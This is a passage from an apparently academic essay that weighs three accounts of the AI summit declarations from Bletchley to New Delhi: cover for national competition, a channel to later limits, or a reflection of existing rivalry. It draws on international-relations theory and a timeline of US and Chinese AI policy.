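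Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that they could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more repressive. This is the most important limit for the cover view, which depends on ratification having encouraged repression.

Summit declarations also differ from treaties in ways that make the comparison uncertain. They probably confer less legitimacy, because governments give up less to sign them, but they also lack the committees that collect information on treaty violations. Campaigners may also exert less opposing pressure. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that civil society and academics have had a limited role in shaping the summits' agendas and outcomes. But Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui measured citizens' memberships rather than seats at conferences,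 and groups excluded from a summit can still campaign at home.

### How the cover would work at an AI summit

Brunsson's separation of talk from action is easy to see at the summits. Campaigners, safety researchers and worried voters get a declaration, while companies, investors and security officials get subsidies, computing power, export controls and light regulation. But the declarations give cover for these competitive policies only if they also reduce opposition to them.

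A summit declaration could give cover for national competition by helping a minister explain why the government is paying to speed up a technology that it has itself called potentially catastrophic. The minister can point to the declaration, the countries that signed it and the next summit, where the discussion will continue. Abiri (2025) remarks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again. Even that commitment was not legally binding, but the next meeting still gives governments a convenient reason to put off a decision.

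A summit declaration may protect a government from criticism better than a national statement would, because rivals sign the same text. Domestic critics find it harder to call their government uniquely reckless when the United States, China and the European Union have all agreed to similar wording. The signatories also have less reason to criticize one another, since each has publicly treated the others as responsible partners. Meyer and Rowan describe the same kind of tact inside organizations, where people protect each other's reputations by avoiding close scrutiny.

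A summit is also a good place to announce competitive policies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes building on the summits, notes that attending governments can use them as a "hook" for their own initiatives. According to CEPA, spending plans and rollout targets filled the main stage in Paris. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* says that public-interest AI was formally important to the French summit, but that news coverage mostly repeated Emmanuel Macron's boasts about France's champions in the AI race.

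Macron's boasting does not fit the idea that the declarations simply concealed national competition. Proponents of the cover view can answer that reassuring words may compensate for a policy without hiding it, just as everyone in Brunsson's city could see the town hall. But the words can only compensate if the worried audience hears them. If the coverage was mainly about national champions, the Paris statement probably reassured few people beyond those who follow summit texts.

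Cover also helps a government only where competing is unpopular. Abiri describes a bipartisan consensus in Washington that regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China. A president who holds that view gains little by softening opposition to it. Leaders in Beijing have called AI a strategic technology and face no opposition party that could punish them for pursuing it. The cover argument is more plausible for democracies where many voters want strict rules, such as some in Europe. It may therefore apply least to the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

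### Critics who make parts of the argument

Abiri comes close to arguing that the declarations gave cover for national competition. He writes that Washington and Beijing hold high-profile talks while quietly putting national strategies first and trying to outdo each other. At Bletchley, China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. Abiri reads the remark as an implicit warning against restrictive rules and says that China promotes responsible innovation abroad while keeping its own rules flexible. But he treats weak declarations as a result of the race, because governments that fear losing avoid binding limits. He does not argue that the declarations made the race worse.

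In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) see a clear shift at the Paris and New Delhi summits from safety towards innovation and "the projection of national AI champions". They argue that the New Delhi summit looked more inclusive than it was, because its organizers promised democratization but excluded civil society groups from the main discussions. However, they worry mainly that companies will capture words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation", a different problem from governments using a declaration to excuse an AI race.

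Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* contrasts a "din of declarations" with what it describes as countries scaling down AI regulation in 2025. It attributes the change to American strategic interests and corporate lobbying, neither of which depends on the declarations. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticizes governments for putting on a "pantomime of progress" and doing nothing. Such a display could serve as cover, but it could also just waste time. Both pieces describe a gap between what governments said and what they did. The argument that the declarations gave cover for national competition goes further, claiming that what governments said made their conduct easier.

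### Whether the words caused the deeds

The main objection to the cover view is that a gap between what governments declared and what they did does not show that the declarations caused their actions. Abiri explains the same gap with cause and effect reversed, and some of his evidence predates the summits. China dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI services in July 2023, almost four months before Bletchley, so it cannot have needed the declaration as cover.

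The gap may also be unplanned. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) interviewed 169 company executives and concluded that decoupling can result from managers trying to learn what to do under inconsistent and fast-changing pressures. Governments facing new AI models every few months are in a similar position. A declaration could still give cover, because it can reduce opposition whether or not anyone meant it to, but the gap does not prove that governments had a strategy.

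Another possibility is that governments mean different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed which terms appear near each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with health, and in American ones with robustness and reliability. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely associated with stability. They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under a shared vocabulary. If so, each could keep a summit promise as it understood it and still look hypocritical to the others. But the texts they analysed include laws, executive orders and strategy documents, so the differences may partly reflect the kinds of text each government produces.

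A state that subsidizes AI after signing the Bletchley Declaration may not be contradicting itself, because it breaks no promise, unlike a state that tortures prisoners after ratifying the torture convention. Supporters of the cover view can reply that it is still inconsistent to warn of catastrophic harm and then fund faster development of more powerful models. Some people, however, sincerely believe that their country must lead to keep the technology safe. Abiri cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argued to Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A government that agrees with Amodei can sign a safety declaration and fund a national programme without seeing any conflict between the two.

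These objections do not refute the view that the declarations gave cover for competition, but they show that its supporters need evidence about whether the declarations made competing less politically damaging. More examples of governments signing and then competing would not help, because every rival explanation predicts those too.

### What the view predicts

If the declarations gave cover for national competition, governments would likely accept alarming language more readily than modest checks. A sentence about catastrophe commits them to little, while a deadline or a published assessment could expose the gap between what they declared and what they did. Negotiators would therefore likely remove monitoring first and keep the expressions of concern. The changes to the Paris drafts fit this only partly, because governments removed the monitoring but had also stopped describing severe dangers.

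The view also predicts that ministers will cite the declarations more often when a competitive policy faces more opposition at home. If they regularly defend unpopular subsidies or looser rules without mentioning a declaration, the declarations are probably not protecting them from criticism.

If the declarations gave cover, a government that refuses to sign should also face more criticism, at home or from allies, than one that signs and competes just as hard. That criticism should be about its AI policy and last longer than a few days of bad headlines about the summit.

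The view would be weaker if opponents got a government to drop or narrow a competitive policy by quoting the declaration it had signed, because signing would then have made competition harder.

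## The case that the declarations kept a way open to later limits

On the channel view, vague wording is often the most that rival governments can agree on at first, and a weak text can make a stronger one easier to negotiate later. Supporters of the cover view instead see vague wording as a way for governments to avoid acting. If the channel view is right, a declaration should be judged by how later negotiators can use it, so a burst of AI spending in the year after a summit is weak evidence either way.

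### Why governments choose soft law

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal grade international agreements by how far they oblige states, how precise their rules are, and how much authority they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. Under this scheme, which Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, weakness on any one measure makes an agreement soft, and the Bletchley Declaration is weak on all three.

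Binding agreements make promises more believable because breaking them has more serious consequences. For the same reason, governments bargain over them fiercely and at length, and find them hard to change afterwards. A non-binding text is quicker to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty. Governments can adjust it as they learn, and may promise more if they don't have to worry about enforcement. Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically charged, ratification at home would be difficult, or some states would gain more than others. Nearly all of these conditions applied to AI in November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

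A weak agreement may also lead to a stronger one. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that states usually approach strong cooperation through "way stations" such as non-binding declarations and agreements among a few countries. Governments hold back because they are unsure about the problem, their partners and the political reaction at home and abroad. Moving gradually lets them limit their commitments while they are unsure and go further once they know more. They can add detail to a general agreement, add members to a small one, or turn a voluntary text into a binding one.

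So far the summit governments have made progress only on membership, which grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi. The texts' legal force has not changed, and their content on severe risks has disappeared. This is an unusual version of the route through wider membership, in which a small group normally agrees on something and others join it later. The summit governments instead wrote a new text each time and gained signatures while removing content. Under the theory, soft law also does not necessarily harden. Shaffer and Pollack quote Abbott and Snidal's remark that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms", so some governments may regard a declaration as sufficient.

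### Holding governments to their words

Rhetorical entrapment means holding a government to its own public words, so that it suffers if it openly contradicts them. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used the idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. When the Union's forerunner had twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Poorer members expected to lose farm and regional subsidies to the newcomers. The applicants had little leverage, since most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the Union, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' external trade. The Union still opened accession talks in 1998.

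In Schimmelfennig's account, the process starts with a community whose members share a standard of proper conduct and have publicly endorsed it, out of belief or for advantage. Later, one government wants to do something that conflicts with the standard, and another member, perhaps for selfish reasons, points out the inconsistency. The first government would lose credibility with the others if it defied the standard, so it backs down, even if it hasn't changed its mind. For example, Western European governments had long described their project as a community of liberal democracies, so they could not easily turn away countries that had become liberal democracies.

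Voters had little influence on the decision, since public support for enlargement was low and no member government feared losing an election by opposing it. This supports the channel view, because few voters read summit declarations. But a government under pressure to meet a standard can play it down, reinterpret it, deny that it applies or appeal to a competing one, and all of these are easier when the standard is vague. Schimmelfennig also concedes that he has no direct evidence that worries about credibility decided the matter, and he relies largely on the fact that opponents stopped making certain arguments.

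In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI. A later negotiator could quote these words to a signatory that calls the danger imaginary or a purely domestic matter. They would help much less against a government that accepts the danger but insists that its own policy is the right response. That government could cite the declaration's permissive clauses in its defence.

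The United States and China also lack the kind of community that Schimmelfennig describes, and a new administration can disown its predecessor's statements with few consequences. Entrapment is therefore most plausible among allies and on narrow questions, such as whether countries should study severe risks together.

Someone must also keep a record of what governments promised. Global Network Initiative found no framework for tracking summit commitments and warned that they could become "performative". *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises that Partnership on AI will track how far the commitments from all four summits have been carried out. An outside group can expose a broken promise, but Schimmelfennig's mechanism works best when other governments take up the complaint.

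### Evidence that rivals share

Governments may fail to cooperate because they do not know what their interests are. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argued that when a problem is technical and its consequences are hard to estimate, officials turn to specialists to interpret it. He called a network of such specialists an epistemic community if its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

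The specialists give officials in several countries similar accounts of cause and effect. Some gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, where their interpretation becomes part of routine work. Governments then begin to define their interests in similar ways, which makes policy easier to coordinate. Haas thought such cooperation could last even after the balance of power that first supported it had changed.

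Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally. That community was made up of several factions that had common ground against shared rivals. AI researchers disagree sharply about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced systems, but Adler's account suggests that they could influence governments without settling the question.

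At Bletchley, governments put "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks first on their agenda. All the attending countries, including China, welcomed Britain's plan for a scientific report, according to the UK government. An advisory panel with representatives of those countries would guide the writers. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute. The report and the institutes are the summit governments' most direct attempt to create the kind of expert influence that Haas describes.

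Haas cautioned that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert networks. In a study from the same journal issue, John Ikenberry found that experts on the postwar economic settlement could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Frontier AI is now at the centre of such conflict. Better evidence could even speed up competition, because a government that learns what the strongest models can do may decide that it has to own one first instead of becoming more cautious.

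### Meeting again

International negotiations take work to set up. Someone has to decide whom to invite, what to discuss and which words everyone can accept, and officials have to learn what their counterparts can concede. Governments that meet regularly can avoid doing all of this again. They can start from the last text, and the date of the next meeting gives them a deadline.

Velasco and colleagues credit the regular schedule of summits with turning early discussions into firm commitments. At Bletchley, for example, governments planned to meet again in 2024. That plan led to the Seoul summit, where governments persuaded companies to promise to present risk-management frameworks in Paris. The companies could hardly have made that promise if no Paris summit had been planned.

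Earlier declarations help later negotiators less when the participants and the subject keep changing. China endorsed neither Seoul text, the United States did not endorse the Paris one, and each host brought a new agenda. Shaffer and Pollack describe how the World Trade Organization's committees and dispute panels make later bargaining easier, because members have a permanent place to interpret and extend the rules. The summits have no such bodies, so any help they give later negotiators is probably modest.

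### What Bletchley left for a later negotiator

Negotiators seeking limits on frontier AI today could build on three results of the Bletchley summit, which were a sentence on catastrophic risk that the United States and China both accepted, a precedent for inviting China, and a continuing series of meetings. China's involvement was limited even then. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the ten countries that joined the European Union and leading AI companies on the second day to discuss testing new models.

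The UK government also listed stricter policies that participants had raised and agreed to discuss again at later summits. One was that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until proven safe and require it to pass through "gates" before release. Participants also discussed government testing early in a model's training, standards for how often a system may fail or surprise people, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The list comes from Britain's summary as chair, so it commits nobody, but it shows that governments heard these ideas in 2023 and stayed in the talks.

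Negotiators would still have to supply almost everything that makes a limit work. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI is relative, so an inspector could not use it to decide which models to inspect. Governments set no threshold for capability or computing power. Haydn Belfield reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that national rules were converging on extra scrutiny for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A treaty would need such a figure, or some other test that outsiders can check. Governments at Bletchley also provided no means of verification and only encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency".

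### What supporters expect from the series

Belfield hopes that the summits will lead gradually to an AI agency resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Government institutes would test frontier models and develop their network. Governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, then monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. He expects the existing bodies to create pressure to close loopholes and prevent free-riding, although the process might take years or decades.

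Access to advanced chips would be an important reason to join. Members would build on existing export controls by refusing to supply countries without certified regulation. Belfield therefore expects governments to enforce limits partly with a tool they already use to compete. This use of export controls makes it harder to treat national competition and a path to restraint as opposites, and it might make China less willing to accept his plan.

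Velasco and colleagues had more modest aims in their memo of January 2025. Its 30 authors included Snidal, Belfield, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They proposed that a core group of 15 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union work on advanced AI, while a wider group discussed its public benefits. They also wanted a small team to stay on from one summit to the next, hosts chosen two years ahead, and interim meetings to check progress on earlier commitments. None of their six main recommendations was a binding limit. They evidently expected the summits to make commitments more reliable before anyone could make them binding.

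The memo warned that political attention could wane and the series could lose its focus. It also argued that a scope as broad as France's could draw the summits into wider regulatory disputes. The Paris and New Delhi texts support the concern about focus. In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues saw growing international engagement at both summits, which is true if engagement is measured by attendance and signatures.

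Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials mentioned interest from Japan and the United Arab Emirates in hosting future summits. The series will probably survive for some years, but governments also host summits for the prestige, and their interest does not mean that they want limits.

### Delay and dilution

Supporters of the view that the declarations kept a way open to later limits can point to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, weak agreements that people used years later. But such an opening can go unused for decades, and delay may do more harm with AI. Developers replace frontier models within months, and a limit that arrives in the 2040s could come long after it was needed. The view also becomes impossible to test if its supporters can always answer that the right moment has not yet come.

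Dilution is a more serious problem, because it means further summits could make the channel worse. Shaffer and Pollack argue that earlier scholars overlooked how often states use one international text to undermine another. Governments that dislike an agreement promote a different one, often in a forum that suits them better. Their example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree about who should bear the burden.

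The United States and China have good reason to disagree about how to share the burden of limits on AI. An equal ceiling on the size of training runs would help China catch up, for example, while a freeze on each country's total computing power would preserve the American lead. Shared evidence and regular meetings can reduce mistrust, but they can't determine which limit is fair.

A government that dislikes the Bletchley wording can treat the New Delhi declaration, the latest and most widely endorsed, as the current consensus without renouncing the earlier one. If officials preparing for Geneva start from the latest text, those who care about severe risks will have to argue for putting the word "risk" back in.

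Governments have not withdrawn the earlier declarations, which supports the view that the declarations kept a way open to later limits. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration five months after the Seoul summit, so at least one government did not think a newer text had replaced it. Governments can still use the older wording, but doing so will get harder after each summit that leaves it out.

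### Evidence to look for by 2028

The sixth summit is due in 2028, five years after Bletchley. That is long enough for some results to appear if the declarations kept a way open to later limits.

If this view is right, governments negotiating firmer rules on frontier AI, in any forum, would reuse wording from the Bletchley Declaration or from the Seoul ministers' account of severe risks. Rival governments would rely on some of the same scientific findings, and the bodies producing those findings would outlast changes of government and unfriendly summits. A government confronted with its own summit promises would sometimes give way or drop an objection, and would otherwise at least try to show that it had kept them.

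If the United States and China agreed to a serious limit on frontier AI without drawing on the summits' wording, evidence or contacts, that would count heavily against the view, because the declarations would have done nothing to keep that limit possible.

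## The case that the declarations followed the competition and did not shape it

On the reflection view, the declarations changed little. Proponents of the cover view and the channel view disagree about whether the declarations did harm or good, but both groups assume they had an effect. Two arguments from the study of international relations support the reflection view, and so do many of the dates.

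### Agreements that ask little of states

Realists explain world politics mainly by states' competition for power. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, the realist Mearsheimer (1994) challenged the hope that bodies such as NATO would keep the peace in Europe after the Cold War. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some ability to attack others, that none can be certain of another's intentions, that each wants above all to survive, and that each plans strategically to do so. He concludes that states often cooperate, but that fear of one another limits how far they go. In his view, great powers accept rules that suit them, so the rules reflect the distribution of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior".

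A realist would expect the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI only if it did not restrict their own programmes. The permissive clauses in the Bletchley Declaration fit that expectation.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would invest in institutions if they made no difference. Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and preferred a more comforting theory. Keohane and Martin found this hard to believe because realism dominated policy discussions. Their objection is a good one for NATO, which costs its members a great deal, but weaker for the AI summits, which take so few days a year that prestige alone could justify them.

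The Paris declaration is harder for the realist account to explain. If declarations only recorded the distribution of power, governments would hardly have issued one that the United States, the leading AI power, refused to sign. A realist can reply that the United States then ignored the text without consequence, and a year later signed a declaration that committed it to less.

The other argument comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Other scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that this doesn't follow, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting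 rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at their concerts and at concerts in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues therefore looked at what they called the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated the idea with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheats takes longer retaliation. A 5 per cent cut holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasts for ever, the largest cut that holds is about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5 per cent interest rate, but the general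 result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

Summit declarations have no enforcement, so if this argument is right, they should require almost nothing that governments would not have done anyway, and none of them calls for restraint. The argument also explains how the later declarations could gain signatures while losing content. If nearly every government has kept to the New Delhi declaration, that is little evidence of restraint.

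The two arguments have different implications for later limits. Mearsheimer doubts that institutions can do much in any form. Downs and colleagues allow that states could agree to deep limits if violations carried heavy enough penalties. They also accept that a shallow agreement may bring large benefits, and their measure does not capture the shared evidence and regular contact that supporters of the channel view care about. Their work shows that keeping an easy promise is poor evidence of cooperation, but it does not show that the promise had no effect.

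### Talk of a race before the summits

In July 2017, more than six years before Bletchley, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the British company DeepMind had encouraged Chinese investment in AI by beating the world champion at the board game Go. In November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that people were increasingly using the rhetoric of a race. They warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, even before anyone was really racing.

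In June 2018, Hogarth argued in *AI Nationalism* that progress in machine learning would destabilize relations between states. Five years later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which also cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Britain's 2021 strategy set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower".

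American companies had their own reasons to promote the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same argument to sell AI to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, and it submitted the 2024 request in March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley summit.

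The Biden administration, which endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, seems to have thought in similar terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts a January 2025 Axios report that senior administration officials had been "unusually blunt in private" about weighing every move by whether it would keep China from winning. This suggests that they did not need a summit to persuade them to compete. However, the report is a journalist's summary of background conversations, and a supporter of the cover view could also cite it as evidence that officials said one thing at summits and another in private.

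The idea for the summit came partly from national ambition. In 2018 a House of Lords committee noted that Britain invested far less in AI than the United States or China. It warned that the country could either define "a realistic role for itself" or become a passive observer. One role it proposed was convening other countries, starting with a summit in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues treat the Bletchley summit as the eventual result. If they are right, Britain hosted it partly to compete for influence as a middle-sized AI power.

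### The dispute over whether there is a race

Some scholars doubt that the United States and China are in a race at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is "far from clear" that the two are racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun, although American rhetoric was moving that way. (AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

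Evidence from China partly supports them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to drug discovery. Transformer adds that China's main AI initiative does not mention AGI and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. However, the latest five-year plan cautiously promises to explore ways of developing general AI.

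The sceptics are less independent of one another than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper on race rhetoric and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote his judgement that "US-associated actors" constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, disagrees with him about China. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Edelman called the race partly an after-the-fact rationalization of American policy, but thought it was more deeply built into Chinese policy. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because, as Abiri notes, they have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive revisions of its rules.

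Much of this dispute is about AGI, but governments can compete in AI without pursuing AGI. Chan himself compares China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project, and the United States is using export controls to try to stay ahead. The two countries are therefore competing in AI even if neither government is racing to build a superintelligence.

The sceptics' argument also raises a problem for the reflection view. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 said the new American AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but if a government's words about a race can weaken advocates of caution in a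 rival country, words about shared danger might strengthen them. Supporters of the reflection view have to explain why statements about a race would matter if statements about shared danger do not.

### National policies and summits in order

| Date | Summit | National policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | China plans to become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 7 October 2022 | | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
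| 17 October 2023 | | The United States tightens those controls |
| 30 October 2023 | | Executive Order 14110 requires US developers to report the largest training runs and share safety-test results |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | |
| 24 October 2024 | | A US national security memorandum seeks American leadership in AI and wider use of it by security agencies |
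| 13 January 2025 | | The United States announces its chip diffusion rule, which sets export limits for most of the world; Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 21 January 2025 | | Donald Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres |
| 23 January 2025 | | Executive Order 14179 aims to "sustain and enhance" American AI dominance |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | |
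| 23 July 2025 | | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 24 November 2025 | | The Genesis Mission order directs the US Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science |
| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi | |
| 2 June 2026 | | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary government access to frontier models before release |
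| 5 June 2026 | | A US national security memorandum replaces the one from October 2024 |

Some policies in the table had aims besides competition. Executive Order 14110 imposed obligations on American companies, and China presented its 2025 plan as a programme for international cooperation. But both governments were trying to shape the rules others would follow.

The dates are the clearest evidence that competition did not begin with the summits. China's 2017 plan and the American chip controls of October 2022 came before any declaration. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of AI in general became concern about China in particular around 2021 and 2022. According to Chan, the chip controls and earlier American restrictions sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government, which made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Nvidia had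 at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese firms had nearly 41 per cent of it in 2025. Each side's actions explain much of what the other did, without reference to the summits.

Domestic politics accounts for much of the rest. Four of the policies in the table date from an eleven-day period in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, when the US presidency was also changing hands. Biden's officials had to publish the diffusion rule before Trump took office on 20 January, and Trump's staff wanted early orders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on inauguration day, which gave the new administration another argument for deregulation. The British plan came from a government elected the previous July. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House nearly signed the June 2026 order in late May,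 and had invited AI executives to the ceremony before abruptly postponing it.

However, a policy that came before a summit may still have been influenced by it, because governments can act early when they know a summit is coming. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before Bletchley. His staff had known the date of the summit for weeks, so they may have wanted American rules in place before other countries met to discuss AI. If so, the summit encouraged a safety measure, which is the opposite of what the cover view predicts.

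The dates also don't show what would have happened without the summits. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating that from states' position when they signed, or from the trend before then. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI had already more than doubled before Bletchley, so continued growth afterwards would not need a new explanation. But ChatGPT appeared only a year before the summit and models improved quickly from then on, so any push from the declarations would be very hard to separate from the effect of the technology.

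### One administration, two choices

Signing a summit declaration made no visible difference to how the Trump administration justified its AI policy. The administration refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi, so its statements after each summit can be compared without a change of president. In July 2025, five months after the refusal, it called for the removal of "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that the United States could innovate faster than its competitors. In June 2026, less than four months after signing, it opened Executive Order 14409 by crediting the American lead to talented companies and a refusal to burden them with regulation. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump was still writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September.

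The June order did introduce some oversight. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, although the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. This resembles the Bletchley agreement on testing, but the New Delhi text did not ask for it. The order also does not directly mention testing, and it gives leading roles to the Treasury and security agencies. Worries about cyberattacks explain the oversight better than the summit does.

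This comparison has its own weakness, since the New Delhi declaration required so little that it hardly tests whether signing a declaration can constrain a government. The fate of Executive Order 14110 is a harder test. In September 2024, Haydn Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI regulation was now government policy in the United States, and he expected regular summits to coordinate it with other countries' rules. Four months later, Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The United States had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but neither obliged it to keep the order.

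### What governments cite when they compete

If the declarations gave governments political cover to compete, officials should cite them when defending competitive policies, either as a reason for the policy or as proof that they are acting responsibly. A government's introduction to its own AI plan is a likely place to find such citations.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes in its introduction Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit, in which he attacked "onerous regulation" of AI. The administration thus supported its case for deregulation with its own speech at the summit and not with the declaration, which it had refused to sign. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, mentions no summit in its opening lines, although the United States had signed the New Delhi declaration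 that February.

The British plan comes closer to fitting the cover view. Introducing it, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that Britain had a particular responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities of AI, "as we have done on AI safety" (quoted in Ritchie and colleagues). Kyle was using Britain's safety record, of which Bletchley was the best-known part, to recommend a plan for growth. But he did not cite the declaration, and he may only have been praising Britain.

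American politicians can justify national competition in AI by pointing to the threat from China, so they have little need for a non-binding declaration that China also signed. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Abiri records that Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China at a Senate hearing that May. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan.

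The three introductions support the reflection view, but they are a small sample, and two come from an administration that distrusts international oversight of AI. Searching the full policy documents would be a better test. The October 2024 memorandum is the most important to check, because Biden's government had endorsed both declarations by then and could have cited them. China's July 2025 plan is also important, since Beijing likes to present itself as a supporter of cooperation. If these documents cited a declaration as proof of good conduct, that would be better evidence for the cover view than Kyle's remark.

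### Whether the declarations removed resistance

Supporters of the cover view can accept all the dates and still disagree. A government may plan a policy long before a summit and then find it easier to carry out afterwards because the declaration has reassured people who would have opposed it. Neither the table nor the wording of plans can rule this out. Supporting the claim would require evidence that a summit weakened opposition that had been strong before it.

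By 2022 the British government had settled on a "pro-innovation" approach, which left AI to existing regulators and avoided rules on the technology itself. The release of ChatGPT made this approach look inadequate. Ministers responded by hosting the Bletchley summit and founding the AI Safety Institute, but they did not regulate the development of frontier AI. The summit may have satisfied some of the people who would otherwise have demanded a law.

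The Labour government elected in 2024 came in promising an AI law, so demand for one had evidently survived Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government had not yet delivered it. By then, however, Kyle and Keir Starmer were talking mainly about growth, which is enough to explain the delay. Blaming the declaration would require evidence that ministers or their critics treated it as a substitute for legislation.

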